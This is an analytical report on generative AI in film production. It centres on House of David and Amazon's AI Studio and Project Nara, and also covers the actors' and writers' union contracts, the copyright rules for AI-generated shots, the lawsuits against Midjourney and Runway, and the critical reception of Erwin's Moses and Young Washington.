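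Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, SAG-AFTRA's chief negotiator, told TheWrap that the AI terms taken together were "a fundamental improvement", and that the comparison with replicas greatly narrows the use of synthetic performers. He acknowledged that many members fear a severe loss of work for ordinary actors if studios adopt the technology on a large scale. He expects delay and legal risk to discourage studios, and thinks each dispute would take about a month. A month's delay would matter to a director like Erwin, who shot a miniseries in a week, but less to a studio planning a year ahead. Screen Daily reported that 91.4 per cent of those voting approved the terms.

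The Writers Guild's 2023 and 2026 contracts address AI's threat to writers and do not restrict generated crowds. Under the 2023 agreement, AI cannot count as a writer and its output is not "literary material", according to the law firm DLA Piper (2023). The agreement also requires most series to hire at least three writer-producers. The 2026 contract keeps those protections and requires companies to notify the guild if they license scripts to train commercial AI systems, according to the WGA.

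### Do the generated armies need consent or payment?

Generated crowds mostly don't take jobs from film workers. The soldiers on a distant hillside in *House of David* probably don't depict any particular person, so nobody has a right to refuse their use. The union could demand to bargain only if the soldiers had replaced performers whom the production would otherwise have hired under the union's contract. At the 2026 minimum of $231 a day, 10,000 extras would cost $2.3 million per filming day, and no producer of a $5 million episode would have hired them. Studios had also simulated armies with 3D graphics for decades, and the 2023 definition of generative AI expressly excludes that older technology.

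The contract protects a small number of jobs in each crowd. Producers may not use replicas to replace extras who count towards the "coverage maximum", the number they must employ on union terms before they can hire others outside the contract. *The 2026 SAG-AFTRA Contract* (Hochfeld, 2026) reports that the 2026 agreement raised this number from 25 to 26 for television. The maximum is 85 for cinema films and for streaming productions that cost at least $30 million and run for at least 85 minutes. A television battle might therefore guarantee union terms to 26 extras, at a minimum total cost of about $6,000 a day, whether the finished army has 200 soldiers or 10,000.

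If Erwin's team filmed a dozen real extras as soldiers and placed recognisable copies of them in a different battle, those copies could count as replicas and require the extras' consent. Copies added to the scene the extras were filmed for would probably fall outside the 2023 definition, which covers only scenes in which the extra "did not actually appear". The rules also exempt tiling, an old technique in which a crew films one group of extras in several positions and combines the shots to make a bigger crowd.

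These rights belong to people employed under the American contract. An extra hired locally in Greece probably wasn't, and so would have had to rely on Greek law or any promises the production had made. The union's terms are more likely to have covered the scenes shot in Los Angeles.

Producers would find it harder to justify generated extras in a palace scene than in a battle scene. Two hundred human extras would cost about $46,000 a day at the minimum rate, which a large drama might well pay if it had a big enough set. Under the 2026 terms, the union could argue that generated courtiers had taken roles that humans would have played. The producer could answer that the set held only 20 people and, like Erwin, that the show would not exist at a higher cost. An arbitrator would then have to decide whether making the show possible counts as "significant additional value".

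That dispute doesn't involve effects artists or location crews, because neither contract covers them. IATSE, the union that represents many behind-the-scenes workers, accepts AI as a tool for its members as long as it doesn't eliminate their jobs, and its contract treats their use of AI as union work. It negotiates again in 2027, and Hannan recommends that it ask for minimum crew sizes, similar to the writers' staffing rules. Minimums would directly protect jobs on each production, though not those of rotoscoping artists in India. They would also make small productions more expensive, and if Erwin is right about why studios reject shows, some of those productions would never start.

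## What did Amazon say about the series in February 2026?

In a short, fairly cautious statement on 4 February 2026, Amazon's AI Studio cited *House of David* as an example of how film-makers could use AI in future, but did not claim to have made any of the series. The statement appeared near the end of Reuters' *Exclusive-Amazon plans to use AI to speed up TV and film production* (2026), which was based on an interview with Albert Cheng and was mostly about tools that Amazon had not yet released.

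### A new job for Albert Cheng

The AI Studio grew out of a management reshuffle. In August 2025 Mike Hopkins, the head of Prime Video and Amazon MGM Studios, moved Cheng from Prime Video's American business to a role overseeing AI investment and new tools, according to TheWrap's *Amazon Consolidates Prime Video Exec Role Into Sports and Advertising*. Cheng had joined Amazon in 2018 after business and digital jobs at Disney and ABC. Hopkins told staff in a memo that Cheng would "lead content creation" alongside the studio's technology team, so the job covered making programmes as well as software.

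Cheng later told Masunaga that the unit had started "last fall". Both dates could be right, since he took the post in August and then had to gather a team. TheWrap's *Amazon Original Sports Content Head Matt Newman Joins AI Studios Division* lists four senior appointments, all from inside Amazon. Matt Newman, who had commissioned sports documentaries, became head of live action. Ken Nakada, another live-action executive, had been head of virtual production, which includes work with LED walls. Jessica Fan took charge of animation, and June Lee took charge of business development and operations.

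In February, Cheng described the unit as a "startup" run on Jeff Bezos's "two pizza" principle, that a team should be small enough to feed with two pizzas. Most of its members were product engineers and scientists, with a smaller group of creative and business staff, according to the full Reuters text in Interaksyon.

Amazon was also recruiting creative executives. Broadcast International's *Albert Cheng-led division is paying up to £135,000 per year* describes an advertisement for executives to lead "GenAI live-action projects" for up to $183,900 a year. Applicants needed at least five years' experience as a creative executive and "advanced mastery" of generative techniques. Amazon evidently expected the AI Studio to produce its own films or series as well as software, since a unit that only wrote software would not need creative executives.

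### What the AI Studio announced

The main news was a closed beta, an invitation-only test of unfinished software. Amazon planned to open it to industry partners in March and expected to have results to share by May. It announced its platform, Project Nara, that month.

Three film-makers were already working with the AI Studio while it explored new tools and how to use them: Robert Stromberg, who directed *Maleficent*, with his company Secret City; Kunal Nayyar, an actor in *The Big Bang Theory*, with his company Good Karma Productions; and Colin Brady, a former animator at Pixar and the effects company ILM. Reuters did not include Erwin in this group, although his was the only series it cited as an example of AI in use.

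Cheng said the tools would cover "the last mile" between consumer AI products and the detailed control that directors need. According to Reuters, the AI Studio's tasks included keeping characters consistent and linking the tools to industry-standard creative software. Erwin's team had faced both problems on *House of David* and had dealt with them largely by hand.

The AI Studio planned to rely on Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing division, and several outside providers of large language models. Those models mainly produce text, so Reuters probably used the term loosely to include image and video generators. Cheng also said it was essential to protect intellectual property and to keep AI-created material from being absorbed into other AI models. Otherwise, if a director uploaded the design of an unreleased monster, a generator could later produce something similar for a competitor.

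### The reasons Cheng gave

Cheng's first reason, he told Reuters, was that high costs limit how much a studio can produce and leave it reluctant to "take great risk".

At the NATPE conference in Miami on the same day, he also said that big shows such as *Fallout* take 24 months to produce and lose a serious part of their audience while viewers wait. He called such a gap "just not economically viable". By contrast, the second season of *House of David* began about seven months after the first, largely because filming started early. Any series can shorten the wait in the same way if a studio commits to it soon enough.

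The February story did not estimate how much Amazon could save. Six weeks later, in Axios' *Hollywood reframes AI as infrastructure, not replacement* (2026), Cheng said Amazon could "fit five movies" into what it usually spends on one. That matches the more optimistic of the two estimates he later gave Masunaga. He did not present either figure as a result from *House of David*.

Amazon also said that writers, directors, actors and character designers would take part at every stage, but this promise does not cover extras or effects artists. Cheng told Axios that the company needs "human inputs in all parts of the creative process" to protect its copyright. American copyright law protects only work with a human author, so Amazon might struggle to stop other companies from copying a series made by software alone. The promise is more believable because Amazon has its own interest in keeping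 it.

### Amazon's job cuts

In its report on these plans, Reuters noted that Amazon had cut about 30,000 corporate jobs since October, including some at Prime Video, in the largest layoffs in the company's history. Reuters wrote that Amazon had cited AI's successes as one of the reasons for the cuts.

Amazon's executives had mostly given other reasons for the cuts. When Amazon announced the first round in October 2025, it told staff it wanted less bureaucracy and fewer layers of management. Amazon (2026) repeated that explanation in January, when it cut about 16,000 more jobs. Andy Jassy, the chief executive, said on an earnings call that the first 14,000 cuts were "not even really AI-driven, not right now, at least", according to Axios' *Amazon CEO says layoffs aren't about AI* (2025). He attributed them to the company's culture. But he said this three months before the second round, and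 "not right now" meant AI could still become a reason later.

The cuts help explain why people in Hollywood might doubt Cheng when he says that AI "won't replace" what humans bring to the work. But they were cuts to office jobs, so they are not evidence of how AI affects film crews.

### The wording on *House of David*

Reuters wrote two sentences about the series. In the version Interaksyon published, the AI Studio "points to its hit series" as "an example of how AI could be used in the future". The reporters then said that Erwin had "seamlessly" edited AI and live-action footage together in the second season's battles to make the scenes bigger "at lower cost".

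Both sentences are the reporters' paraphrase. The reporters did not quote Cheng on the series, so either they or Amazon may have chosen the cautious "could". They also did not attribute "seamlessly" or "at lower cost" to anyone, or say what the cost was lower than, so "at lower cost" doesn't show that AI reduced the season's total cost.

The word "its" is a mistake. The sentence is about the AI Studio, "which launched last August", six months after *House of David* premiered. The reporters presumably meant that the series was Amazon's, but a reader who doesn't know the dates could easily conclude that Cheng's unit made it.

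The statement is true as long as a production had used AI to make battle scenes that Amazon was willing to release, and *House of David* had done that. It would still be true if none of the tools the AI Studio was building turned out to be useful.

The series was probably also the best example available. The AI Studio's beta test was still a month away, so the studio probably had no finished series of its own to show. Few people could judge the example for themselves, though, because the second season was still only on Wonder Project's paid channel.

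### The session in Miami

Cheng and Erwin appeared together at NATPE Global on the day the Reuters story came out. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Plans to Use AI to Speed Up TV, Film Production* (2026) had summarised the story by 10:09 a.m. Miami time, and the half-hour session began at 10:40. Amazon may well have timed the interview to coincide with the session.

The organisers published two descriptions of the session. NATPE Global's *AI in Action*, whose full title included the name of the series, advertised a behind-the-scenes look with Cheng and "the series' creative team" at the tools they had used. NATPE Global's *Unlocking Imagination*, which appears to be the later version, was subtitled "How Amazon MGM Studios Is Empowering Filmmakers with AI", and its description did not name *House of David*. Both versions listed the same time, room and speakers. Erwin was the only member of the creative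 team listed, and Jonathan Verk, who runs a company called Social Department, moderated.

The new title gave Amazon a larger role by presenting a studio that gives film-makers AI, where the original had presented a series and the people who made it. Erwin's account of the first season fits the original better, because his team had started using commercial tools on its own initiative.

In Miami, Cheng called AI "an enhancement not a replacement" for people on both sides of the camera, Broadcast International reported. He said the challenge now was to give creators control. He wanted the industry to settle its rules for AI quickly, before the technology went "in a different direction". He also said the aim was "not wanting the audience to know there is a difference" between programmes made with and without AI.

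Effects artists have always wanted their work to go unnoticed, and Cheng may have meant only that. But if he succeeds, viewers who object to AI will not be able to recognise it on screen and will have to rely on the studio to tell them.

Erwin talked mainly about costs, jobs and the growing number of AI shots. In quotations that Chattaway took from the trade publication Media Play News, Erwin also called AI "a more creative way to work" and a more collaborative one. He compared it with the computer graphics that Steven Spielberg combined with practical effects in *Jurassic Park*. He said the return on investment in the first season had been "great for everyone", but gave no figure.

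He also predicted that *House of David* would become a "time capsule" of how the technology changed from season to season. The description fits a production that kept replacing its tools, but it makes the series harder to present as a demonstration of one company's platform. Both accounts of the session are selective, and in the remarks they quote, neither man credits an AI Studio tool with any shot.

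### How later reports changed the claim

Several reports made the AI Studio sound further ahead than it was. According to The Decoder's *Amazon launches AI Studio to cut film and TV production costs*, Stromberg and Brady were "already testing the tools". The article attributed this to Reuters, which had reported only that the AI Studio was working with them as it explored tools. They may have tried early versions, but the Reuters story doesn't confirm this. The Decoder described Erwin's battle scenes accurately but omitted that Amazon had offered them as an example for the future.

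Broadcast International wrote that Amazon expected to launch its tools in March, but the plan was a test for invited partners. The article also says Erwin predicted that synthetic performers like Tilly Norwood would be "the future of the scripted industry". It almost certainly left out the word "not", which reversed his meaning. The sentence goes on to say that AI would "instead" augment human actors, and Erwin has said he refuses to replace them.

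A second article, Broadcast International's *From Amazon’s AI push to All3’s bullish talk on M&A*, reported that fears of AI replacing human actors on Prime Video "were put to bed" in Miami. Cheng had offered an assurance, and the actors' union was about to begin contract talks with AI a central issue.

Chattaway's newsletter changed the statement about *House of David* the most, saying Amazon was pointing to the series "as proof that this can work". It quoted four paragraphs of the Reuters story but not the one about the series, so its readers could not compare "proof" with the original "example". The stronger word is defensible if "this" means using generative AI in a television drama, but it goes well beyond the evidence if "this" means Amazon's plan to cut costs with its own tools. Many readers will have understood it the second way, because Chattaway's sentence began with that plan.

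## Does the series show that the AI Studio's own tools work?

*House of David* can't show that the AI Studio's tools work, because its makers don't appear to have used any of them. Erwin's team made the AI shots with other companies' software and did much of the work before the AI Studio existed. The series is evidence for hybrid production in general, which Amazon hopes its own tools will make easier.

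### Dates and suppliers

The last episode of the first season came out on 3 April 2025, four months before Amazon launched Cheng's AI Studio, so the studio had no part in it. The second season began airing on 5 October, about two months after the launch. Gunn told Nerdtropolis that the crew was already filming it when the first season aired, so much of its footage also predates the studio. But artists can add generated shots late, and they may still have been finishing the last episodes in October, so the studio had a few months in which it could have helped.

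No published account shows that the series used the AI Studio's own tools. mxdwn reported that the first season's AI generators were all commercial products. In an interview that TheWrap summarised, Erwin said he had experimented with tools from Runway, Luma, Google and Adobe for the second season. Vu Technologies said that its own Gen AI Orchestrator and Nvidia's graphics processors were also used. Its press release names even the maker of the lighting mat among the suppliers, but mentions Prime Video only as the service that carries Wonder Project's channel.

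None of these accounts names anyone from the AI Studio as a contributor either. Ken Nakada, one of the unit's senior appointees, was previously head of virtual production, so he may have advised a series that was using LED walls, but this is only a guess.

Amazon also had a good reason to announce any contribution its own tools made to the series. The AI Studio cited the series as an example in the Reuters story that Interaksyon published. Even one shot made with Amazon's software would have been a much stronger example, but the story doesn't mention one. An Amazon engineer may still have advised the production, or the production may have stored footage on Amazon's servers, but neither would have tested the tools Amazon announced in May 2026.

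Amazon's first documented technical support for Erwin's AI work came in April 2026, when Amazon Web Services (AWS) backed his new company, Innovative Dreams. According to Luma, AWS supplies computing for the new company's research and virtual production, while Luma provides the generative tools. AWS has also invested in Luma, so Amazon has a financial interest in at least one of the outside companies whose tools Erwin has tried.

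The Miami Herald reported that Erwin used models from Kling and Luma for the Red Sea scene in his Moses miniseries. He shot the miniseries early in 2026, and the AI Studio planned to open its test to outside partners only in March, so his choice doesn't show that he had rejected Amazon's tools.

### How Project Nara works

Amazon announced Project Nara at AI on the Lot, a Los Angeles conference. It is a shared workspace where a team can generate and edit video, leave comments and track progress, according to TV Technology's *Amazon MGM Studios, AWS Launch the GenAI Creators’ Fund*. Only Amazon MGM Studios and the creators it selects for a new fund can use it, so outside artists can't test it.

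Amazon hasn't explained step by step how a shot passes through Nara, but the features it has announced suggest how a production could make the shot of a soldier in front of an army. The crew films the actor, and a link between the camera and Amazon's servers preserves the data recorded on set. If that data includes the lens and the height of the camera, artists can match the army to the footage without working those details out later.

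An artist then lays out the hillside in Unreal Engine or in Maya or Blender, two 3D modelling and animation programs. Nara connects to all three, so the artist should be able to send the layout to a generator without leaving a familiar program. Nara chooses the generator. Amazon calls the design "model-agnostic", meaning that it doesn't depend on one AI model and sends each task to the model that suits it best. For example, one model might be better at generating drifting smoke and another at marching soldiers.

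AI agents, programs that can carry out a task in several steps, keep track of the production's "full creative context". In a battle, this could include the shape of the Philistines' shields and the position of the sun, so artists wouldn't have to describe them again for every new clip. A compositor finishes the shot in Nuke, and Nara keeps a record of where the material in the shot came from.

Erwin's team did most of these jobs by choosing and combining separate programs. "It really is how you stack tools together that matters," he told Variety, as mxdwn reported. If he is right, Nara's automatic choice of model could be its most useful feature, but it is also the one for which *House of David* provides the least evidence. The series shows that experienced artists can choose the right generator for a shot. Amazon hasn't published a comparison to show whether software can choose as well as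 they do.

Nara combines outside video models with Amazon's own, which the company trained on "existing IP" (intellectual property) belonging to Amazon MGM Studios. Amazon hasn't listed the outside models. According to TVBEurope's *AWS provides infrastructure for Amazon MGM Studios’ new AI animated projects*, an AWS executive identified Luma and fal, which hosts other developers' models, as partners but did not say whether Nara uses either. If it uses Luma, some of Nara's images will come from a company that Erwin already works with.

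Amazon also says the agents carry context "across titles" and that each production will make the next one faster. This would help a studio that is making a third season with the same fortress and armour. An outside film-maker might object if an unreleased monster design helped another series. Cheng promised in February to keep AI-created material from being absorbed into other AI models, but the description of Nara doesn't cover what can be carried from one production to another inside Amazon.

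| | *House of David*, seasons 1 and 2 | Project Nara |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tool owner | Outside companies, including Runway, Kling and Vu | Amazon owns the platform and some models; other companies own the rest |
| Type of production | Live action with real actors, plus some fully generated shots | Built for animation and live action; the first projects announced are animated |
| Control over consistency | Filmed actors, approved reference pictures and artists who reject bad clips | In-house models, stored production context and links to 3D software |
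| Handling of source material | The team put its own pictures into commercial tools; the terms are not public | Amazon trains models on its own material and keeps provenance records |

### What Amazon's own short film adds

Amazon promises the biggest improvement in consistency. Cheng said in The Decoder's *Amazon builds its own AI production platform* that creators often complain that AI "will not do what you want it to do". Cheng believes today's generators were designed for social media, and that Amazon is turning them into professional tools.

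The best public evidence on whether the AI Studio's own tools work is *Flicker*, a short animated film about an old woman who turns on the lamps in a library. FuzzyPixel, a team inside Amazon MGM Studios, made it with Amazon's scientists. According to Amazon's *How animated short Flicker came to life*, the artists drew the main artwork and built the 3D characters, props and settings by hand. They then fine-tuned AI models on the artwork, which means training existing models further on a smaller set of pictures, and used the 3D objects to direct what the models produced.

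The director, Cris Fudge, had expected this to produce the visuals very quickly. But the team found "random drift in the AI output" and spent more time cleaning up mistakes than telling the story. Erwin's team had run into a similar problem with the falling angels. Fudge's team had taken more precautions, building 3D models of every character by hand, but still could not get the software to follow them closely enough.

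Seungbae Bang, an applied scientist, found a partial solution. Animators pose a 3D character with a rig, a digital skeleton with controls for each joint. Bang's method matched the rig's different states to the AI's output, so that the generated picture followed the animator's pose more precisely. Fudge said this "significantly reduced" the drift.

Amazon doesn't say by how much, or how many hours the artists still spent on corrections. The solution also depended on a scientist who had been assigned to another project and gave up spare time to help. A small production can't count on such help, although it would benefit if Amazon has built the method into Nara. The company says *Flicker* "helped define" its production service, but doesn't say which parts of the film's technology went into it.

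*Flicker* is better evidence about Amazon's tools than *House of David*, because Amazon's staff used and improved them on a film that was completed. The early failures Amazon reports are believable, since a company has little reason to invent them in its own publicity, but its claim of success needs a measurement to support it.

The film also shows why a success in live action may not transfer to a cartoon. A cartoon has no filmed actor whose face stays the same from shot to shot, so the software or the animators have to keep the main characters consistent. But a cartoon doesn't have to match real footage, and a simple style can hide some errors. A live-action series made with Nara would be a closer test of what Amazon hopes to repeat.

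### What Amazon can take from the series

Amazon can reuse the hybrid method with its own software. A crew can film an actor and have artists generate an army behind him whether the generator comes from Runway or Amazon. Nara also connects to Unreal Engine, Nuke and Adobe's suite, which includes Photoshop and After Effects. Those are all four of the traditional programs that Erwin named for the first season. An artist who worked on *House of David* would probably find much of the work familiar.

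The production also gave Amazon a useful list of problems to solve. Erwin said that matching the shots was the hard part of the Goliath scene, and Amazon says Nara addresses character consistency, smooth motion between shots and continuity from one shot to the next. Filming on LED walls in the second season also required speed, because artists had to change backgrounds while the crew was shooting. These problems are common in the industry, so the resemblance doesn't prove that Amazon learned about them from Erwin.

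The series showed that people will pay to watch a drama with several hundred AI shots, though many may not have known about the AI. That lowers one risk for Amazon, and the result should apply to any tool that produces pictures of similar quality.

The savings are harder to apply to the AI Studio, because Erwin's team used tools that other companies had already paid to develop. Amazon has to pay scientists and engineers to build and run Nara. It can spread that cost over many productions, but a figure for one season of *House of David* doesn't show how many it would take for the savings to cover it.

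The tools also keep changing, as Erwin stressed in the remarks that Chattaway reproduced. This favors Nara's model-agnostic design, since Amazon can add a better generator without teaching everyone a new program. But a film-maker using Nara may have to wait for Amazon to connect a new tool and check its legal terms, whereas Erwin could try one on the day it appeared.

### Who owns an AI shot?

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) explains how American law's requirement of a human author applies to AI-generated pictures. Copyright covers what a person expressed in a work, even if the work also contains AI-generated material, but not material generated without enough human control.

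The US Copyright Office considers that written prompts alone don't give a person enough control over the output for copyright protection. A person can still gain protection by creatively selecting, arranging or changing generated pictures, or by giving the software a drawing that remains perceptible in the result. The Office decides case by case. Anyone registering a work with more than a trivial amount of AI-generated material should disclose it and briefly describe the human contribution. American owners generally need to register a work before they can sue over it.

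*Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright* (Mills, 2026) reported that on 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, leaving in place a ruling that denied copyright to an image whose owner said AI had made it with no human involvement. The case didn't settle how much human involvement is enough for copyright, which is the difficult question for a production that mixes human and AI work.

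The episodes of *House of David* are unlikely to lose copyright protection. People wrote, acted, filmed and edited them, and the Copyright Office says that including AI-generated material doesn't affect protection of the larger human work. Protection for individual shots is less certain. When Iskander fights in front of a generated army, copyright protects the footage of him but may not protect the army. If an artist arranged rough 3D soldiers and the software redrew them as Philistines, copyright would probably protect the artist's arrangement, as long as viewers could still see it in the finished shot. Protection is weakest for a shot generated from a written prompt, such as a close-up of a horse, and another company could perhaps copy just that clip.

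It hardly matters if a studio can't stop others from copying a horse that appears for one second. Control over a character's design matters more, because the studio may want to sell toys of the character or bring it back in a sequel. The Copyright Office's best-known decision on this point concerned *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic illustrated with Midjourney. The Office protected the text and the arrangement of words and pictures, but refused to protect the pictures themselves.

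Erwin's team also used Midjourney on the first season. If an artist had generated the design of the angel Samyaza from a prompt and changed very little, the series' owners might struggle to stop someone else from selling a Samyaza figurine. They would have a stronger claim if the design came from an actor's appearance or an artist's own drawing.

For an animated series, the characters are often the most valuable thing the studio owns, so better control could help Amazon legally as well as artistically. The Office based its view of prompts on the technology generally available at the time, and it looks for human control over what appears in the picture. An animator who poses a hand-built character and uses software that keeps the pose has a better claim to copyright than someone who typed a description and chose from fifty results. Bang's method for *Flicker* moves the work closer to the animator's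 approach.

### The lawsuits over Midjourney and Runway

A production that owns its pictures can still face questions about how the image generator was trained. Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025, and Warner Bros. sued it that September. They argue that the company infringed their copyrights and that its software can produce characters such as Darth Vader and Bart Simpson. According to Сизов (2026), in the Ukrainian news report *Midjourney*, the company says that training on pictures of protected characters is fair use, an exception in American law that allows some copying without permission.

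Both suits came after the first season had finished, but a group of artists had already started a separate case, *Andersen v. Stability AI*, in January 2023. Its four defendants include Midjourney and Runway, two of the companies whose generators Erwin's team used for the season.

Much of the dispute in the studios' case against Midjourney has been over evidence. In June 2026, a magistrate judge ordered the studios to hand over some information about their use of AI but rejected Midjourney's broader requests, according to Law360's *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use*. The order covered only AI use that resulted in images and video for consumers. Midjourney then asked the court to remove that limit, as Moon (2026) also reported in *Midjourney wants the Hollywood studios that sued it to show the court*.

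Midjourney wanted records of internal work such as storyboards. It argued that if the studios had trained their own models on unlicensed material for such work, this would show that the practice was normal in the industry. The studios' lead lawyer, David Singer, called the search for documents a fishing expedition and said that his clients weren't trying to shut Midjourney down. Amazon is not one of the studios in the case, but if it builds its own generators, it may one day have to explain its training data in court.

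On 29 September 2026, a judge approved a plan that requires Midjourney to give the studios' lawyers a complete copy of the pictures and video it used to train its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) reports that a named person must also swear that the company has left nothing out. The order almost certainly covers the version Erwin's team used, because Midjourney released version 4 in 2022 and the team worked on the first season in 2024 and early 2025.

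Midjourney is also trying to remove one of the claims against it, that it is responsible for infringement by its users. It relies on a March 2026 Supreme Court ruling that limited internet providers' liability. The studios replied that the ruling still allows claims against companies that intentionally promote infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. The judge had not ruled by mid-October.

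The artists will wait even longer. PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) reports that the next major hearing in their case is on 29 September 2027 and that the court has set no trial date. An answer could come sooner from authors' and news publishers' cases against OpenAI. In late October 2026, Midjourney and Runway asked to file arguments in those cases supporting OpenAI's fair-use defence, according to PayAuthors' *Amicus briefs pile up on summary judgment in the OpenAI cases* (2026). A win for OpenAI wouldn't bind the courts hearing the cases against image generators, but it would give the two companies a useful precedent.

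A ruling against Midjourney would not automatically make *House of David* unlawful, because a copyright owner suing over the series would normally still have to show that a particular shot copied protected work. A studio is more likely to find that a generator it relies on has disappeared, become more expensive or lost some of its abilities between seasons.

### What provenance records can do

According to creativetechorbit's *Amazon Exec Advocates for “AI Assisted” Tax Incentives, Reveals Greenlit Projects*, Cheng said that part of Nara involves tracking human input and provenance so that Amazon can copyright its programmes and make money from them. For a character, a good record would include the artist's first drawing, the pictures the software generated from it and each change the artist made afterwards. The studio could use this record to register the copyright accurately and defend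 it if a competitor challenged it. But the record could weaken the studio's claim if it showed that an artist had typed one sentence and accepted the first result.

Such a record would also show which model made each shot. If a court restricted a generator, a studio could find the affected shots and decide whether to replace them. If somebody complained that a monster looked like theirs, the studio could check whether an artist had used a picture of that person's monster as a reference. A complete record for *House of David* would settle Runway and Kling's competing claims.

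But Nara can record only what happens inside Amazon's system. It can show that a clip came from an outside video model, though not what the developer trained that model on. The studios suing Midjourney needed a court-approved plan and a sworn statement to get that kind of information.

Amazon's own models reduce this risk if the company had the right to use all the material it trained them on, but the announcement doesn't make clear whether it did. The *Flicker* team fine-tuned existing models. If Amazon made Nara's models the same way, each one started as a model already trained on other pictures, and Amazon's films were only the last part of its training.

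## Has the approach worked again since?

In 2026, Erwin released two more productions that combine real actors with generative AI, the miniseries *The Old Stories: Moses* and the cinema film *Young Washington*. He finished them quickly enough to release them within two months of each other, so the method works outside *House of David*. But critics complained about the AI far more than before. The AI Studio's own series are at an earlier stage, and none appears to have premiered by early December 2026.

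### A week on a soundstage

*Moses* came out on 14 May 2026 on Wonder Project's paid channel. Ben Kingsley plays Moses, and David's father, Jesse, tells the story to children. Erwin had filmed most of *House of David* outdoors in Greece, but he shot *Moses* in one week on a Los Angeles soundstage with a crew of about 100. Kingsley had only a short gap before his next job. The Miami Herald reported that such a production would previously have taken six months to prepare.

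Erwin saved time partly by changing the order of the work. Effects artists usually do most of their work after the shoot. On *Moses*, editors and AI artists received footage within minutes and showed the director and cast nearly finished sequences while they were still on the stage. An actor who sees that the wave behind him is taller than he imagined can redo the scene, and a director can spot a bad join before the crew takes down the set.

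For the parting of the Red Sea, the team wrote prompts for video generators from Kling and Luma and tried 18 versions. Generating the water took less than an hour, according to the Miami Herald, compared with weeks by older methods. The crew then projected a tidal wave onto a 360-degree LED wall so that Kingsley could react to it. Producing 18 versions with a traditional simulation would be a large job. However, the reported hour doesn't include the work of matching the water to the shore, the crowd and Kingsley.

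In the palace hallway, where AI turned 20 extras into hundreds, cardboard boxes stood in for columns. The boxes gave the software a solid shape to cover with carvings, and actors could walk behind them or cast shadows on them. Erwin also used AI to extend partly built sets of sand and rock.

The one-week shoot is less surprising given how short the series is. The first episode runs 18 minutes, according to The Bible Artist's *The Old Stories*, and the other two are about the same length. All three together last about an hour, little more than one average episode of *House of David*. American network dramas commonly film an episode in eight or nine days, though they usually have existing sets and don't need to depict an Egyptian army. The first episode is also mostly conversation, and the reviewer compared it to "a short stage drama". Still, Erwin filmed an ancient epic at roughly the pace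 of an ordinary television drama, which is impressive.

### What critics made of *Moses*

Joseph Holmes, who had called the opening battle of *House of David*'s second season "glorious", disliked *Moses*. In Religion Unplugged's *‘The Old Stories’*, he wrote that the AI was too often obvious and that watching generated people in place of extras felt like watching a screensaver. He also spent much of the series trying to work out which people were real, and by the time he had decided that a performance was real, it was over.

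This is a problem for Erwin's rule against replacing actors. Erwin told the Los Angeles Times, in an interview the Miami Herald reprinted, that Kingsley's face was "always real", although AI made him look younger in some scenes. Holmes's reaction suggests that doubts about the crowd can make viewers doubt the star too, even when the director keeps the actor's real performance.

The Bible Artist's reviewer was more tolerant at first. The generated Israelite slaves in the first episode were "pretty glaring", but they appeared only briefly, and the burning bush looked much better. The third episode, which contains the Red Sea scene, relies on crowds for most of its length. The Bible Artist called it the least satisfying of the three and said it was hard to care about artificial people whom viewers had never met. The LED wall had given Kingsley a wave to react to, but the reviewer thought he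 was weaker in this episode because he had to act opposite imaginary people.

The Christian site Plugged In published a more favourable review. In *The Old Stories*, Asay found Kingsley "utterly believable" as both a young prince and an old shepherd, and saw AI as a way for Christian film-makers with small budgets to make their work look good. But his episode notes cover only the first episode, so he may not have seen the AI-generated crowds at the Red Sea.

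Neither negative review blamed AI alone. Holmes thought Jesse's narration kept viewers at a distance and that three short episodes rushed a great story. The Bible Artist wanted fewer events and more scenes between characters. A better script could have fixed some of this with the same tools. The Bible Artist still hoped Wonder Project would try the format again. It accepted that nobody would have paid for traditional effects and sets on such a small project, which is also Erwin's defence.

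Wonder Project and Amazon don't appear to have published viewing figures for *Moses*. The series began on a paid channel, so its early audience would have been far smaller than that of *House of David*'s first season.

### A company to sell the method

Erwin is offering the method to other studios through Innovative Dreams, the Amazon-backed company he launched a month before *Moses* came out. The company has a research lab and an LED stage in Manhattan Beach, near Los Angeles, and also offers visual effects and finishing work. Luma calls the approach "Realtime Hybrid Filmmaking" and says *Moses* was the first project to use it.

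When it launched, the company said it would begin working with other film-makers and studios in the following months, but it didn't name any. Amazon's backing shows that it expects demand for the method. On *Moses*, Erwin was both customer and supplier, and he had every reason to make the method succeed. A studio with no connection to him would be a better test, especially if it paid for one production and then came back with another.

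### *Young Washington* and Project Nara

*Young Washington* matters more to Amazon because Erwin used Project Nara, the AI Studio's own platform, on it. *Young Washington's Controversial AI Use Explained by Director* (D'Silva, 2026) summarises a Variety interview in which Erwin listed Project Nara among his tools, along with Luma and Magnific. The film follows George Washington through the French and Indian War of the 1750s. Wonder Project made it with several partners, and Angel Studios released it in American cinemas on 3 July 2026.

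This appears to be the first live-action release made partly with Nara. Amazon restricts access to the platform, so Erwin presumably got access as a partner. He probably started using it late in the work, because Amazon had planned to open its test to partners in March and the film premiered at the Tribeca Festival in June. D'Silva doesn't say which tool made which shots, so the film is evidence that a director could use Nara on a cinema release, but not that Nara did anything better than the commercial tools used with it.

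About 100 shots involved AI. In one scene, Washington and his companions nearly drown in an icy river. The crew built a 50-foot pool in Ireland and put the actors in it with a raft and artificial ice. Artists used AI to make the pool look like a wide river, which avoided the need for a second location. Erwin said this approach made the scene safer and cheaper. The safety came mainly from using a pool, as film-makers have done for dangerous water scenes for decades.

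In another scene, Erwin filmed two employees in their ordinary clothes and used AI to dress them as British soldiers. This fits less well with his advice in the same interview to do everything possible "for real", since a film about an 18th-century war presumably had British uniforms available.

Complaints began before the film opened. Tan (2026), in *George Washington Biopic Slammed for Reportedly Using AI by Viewers and Critics*, quoted Robert Kojder of Flickering Myth, who saw "unmistakable, hideous generative AI" in the war scenes and said it ruined what immersion there was. Brian Orndorf of Blu-ray.com was less certain, describing "iffy CGI (which looks like AI at times)".

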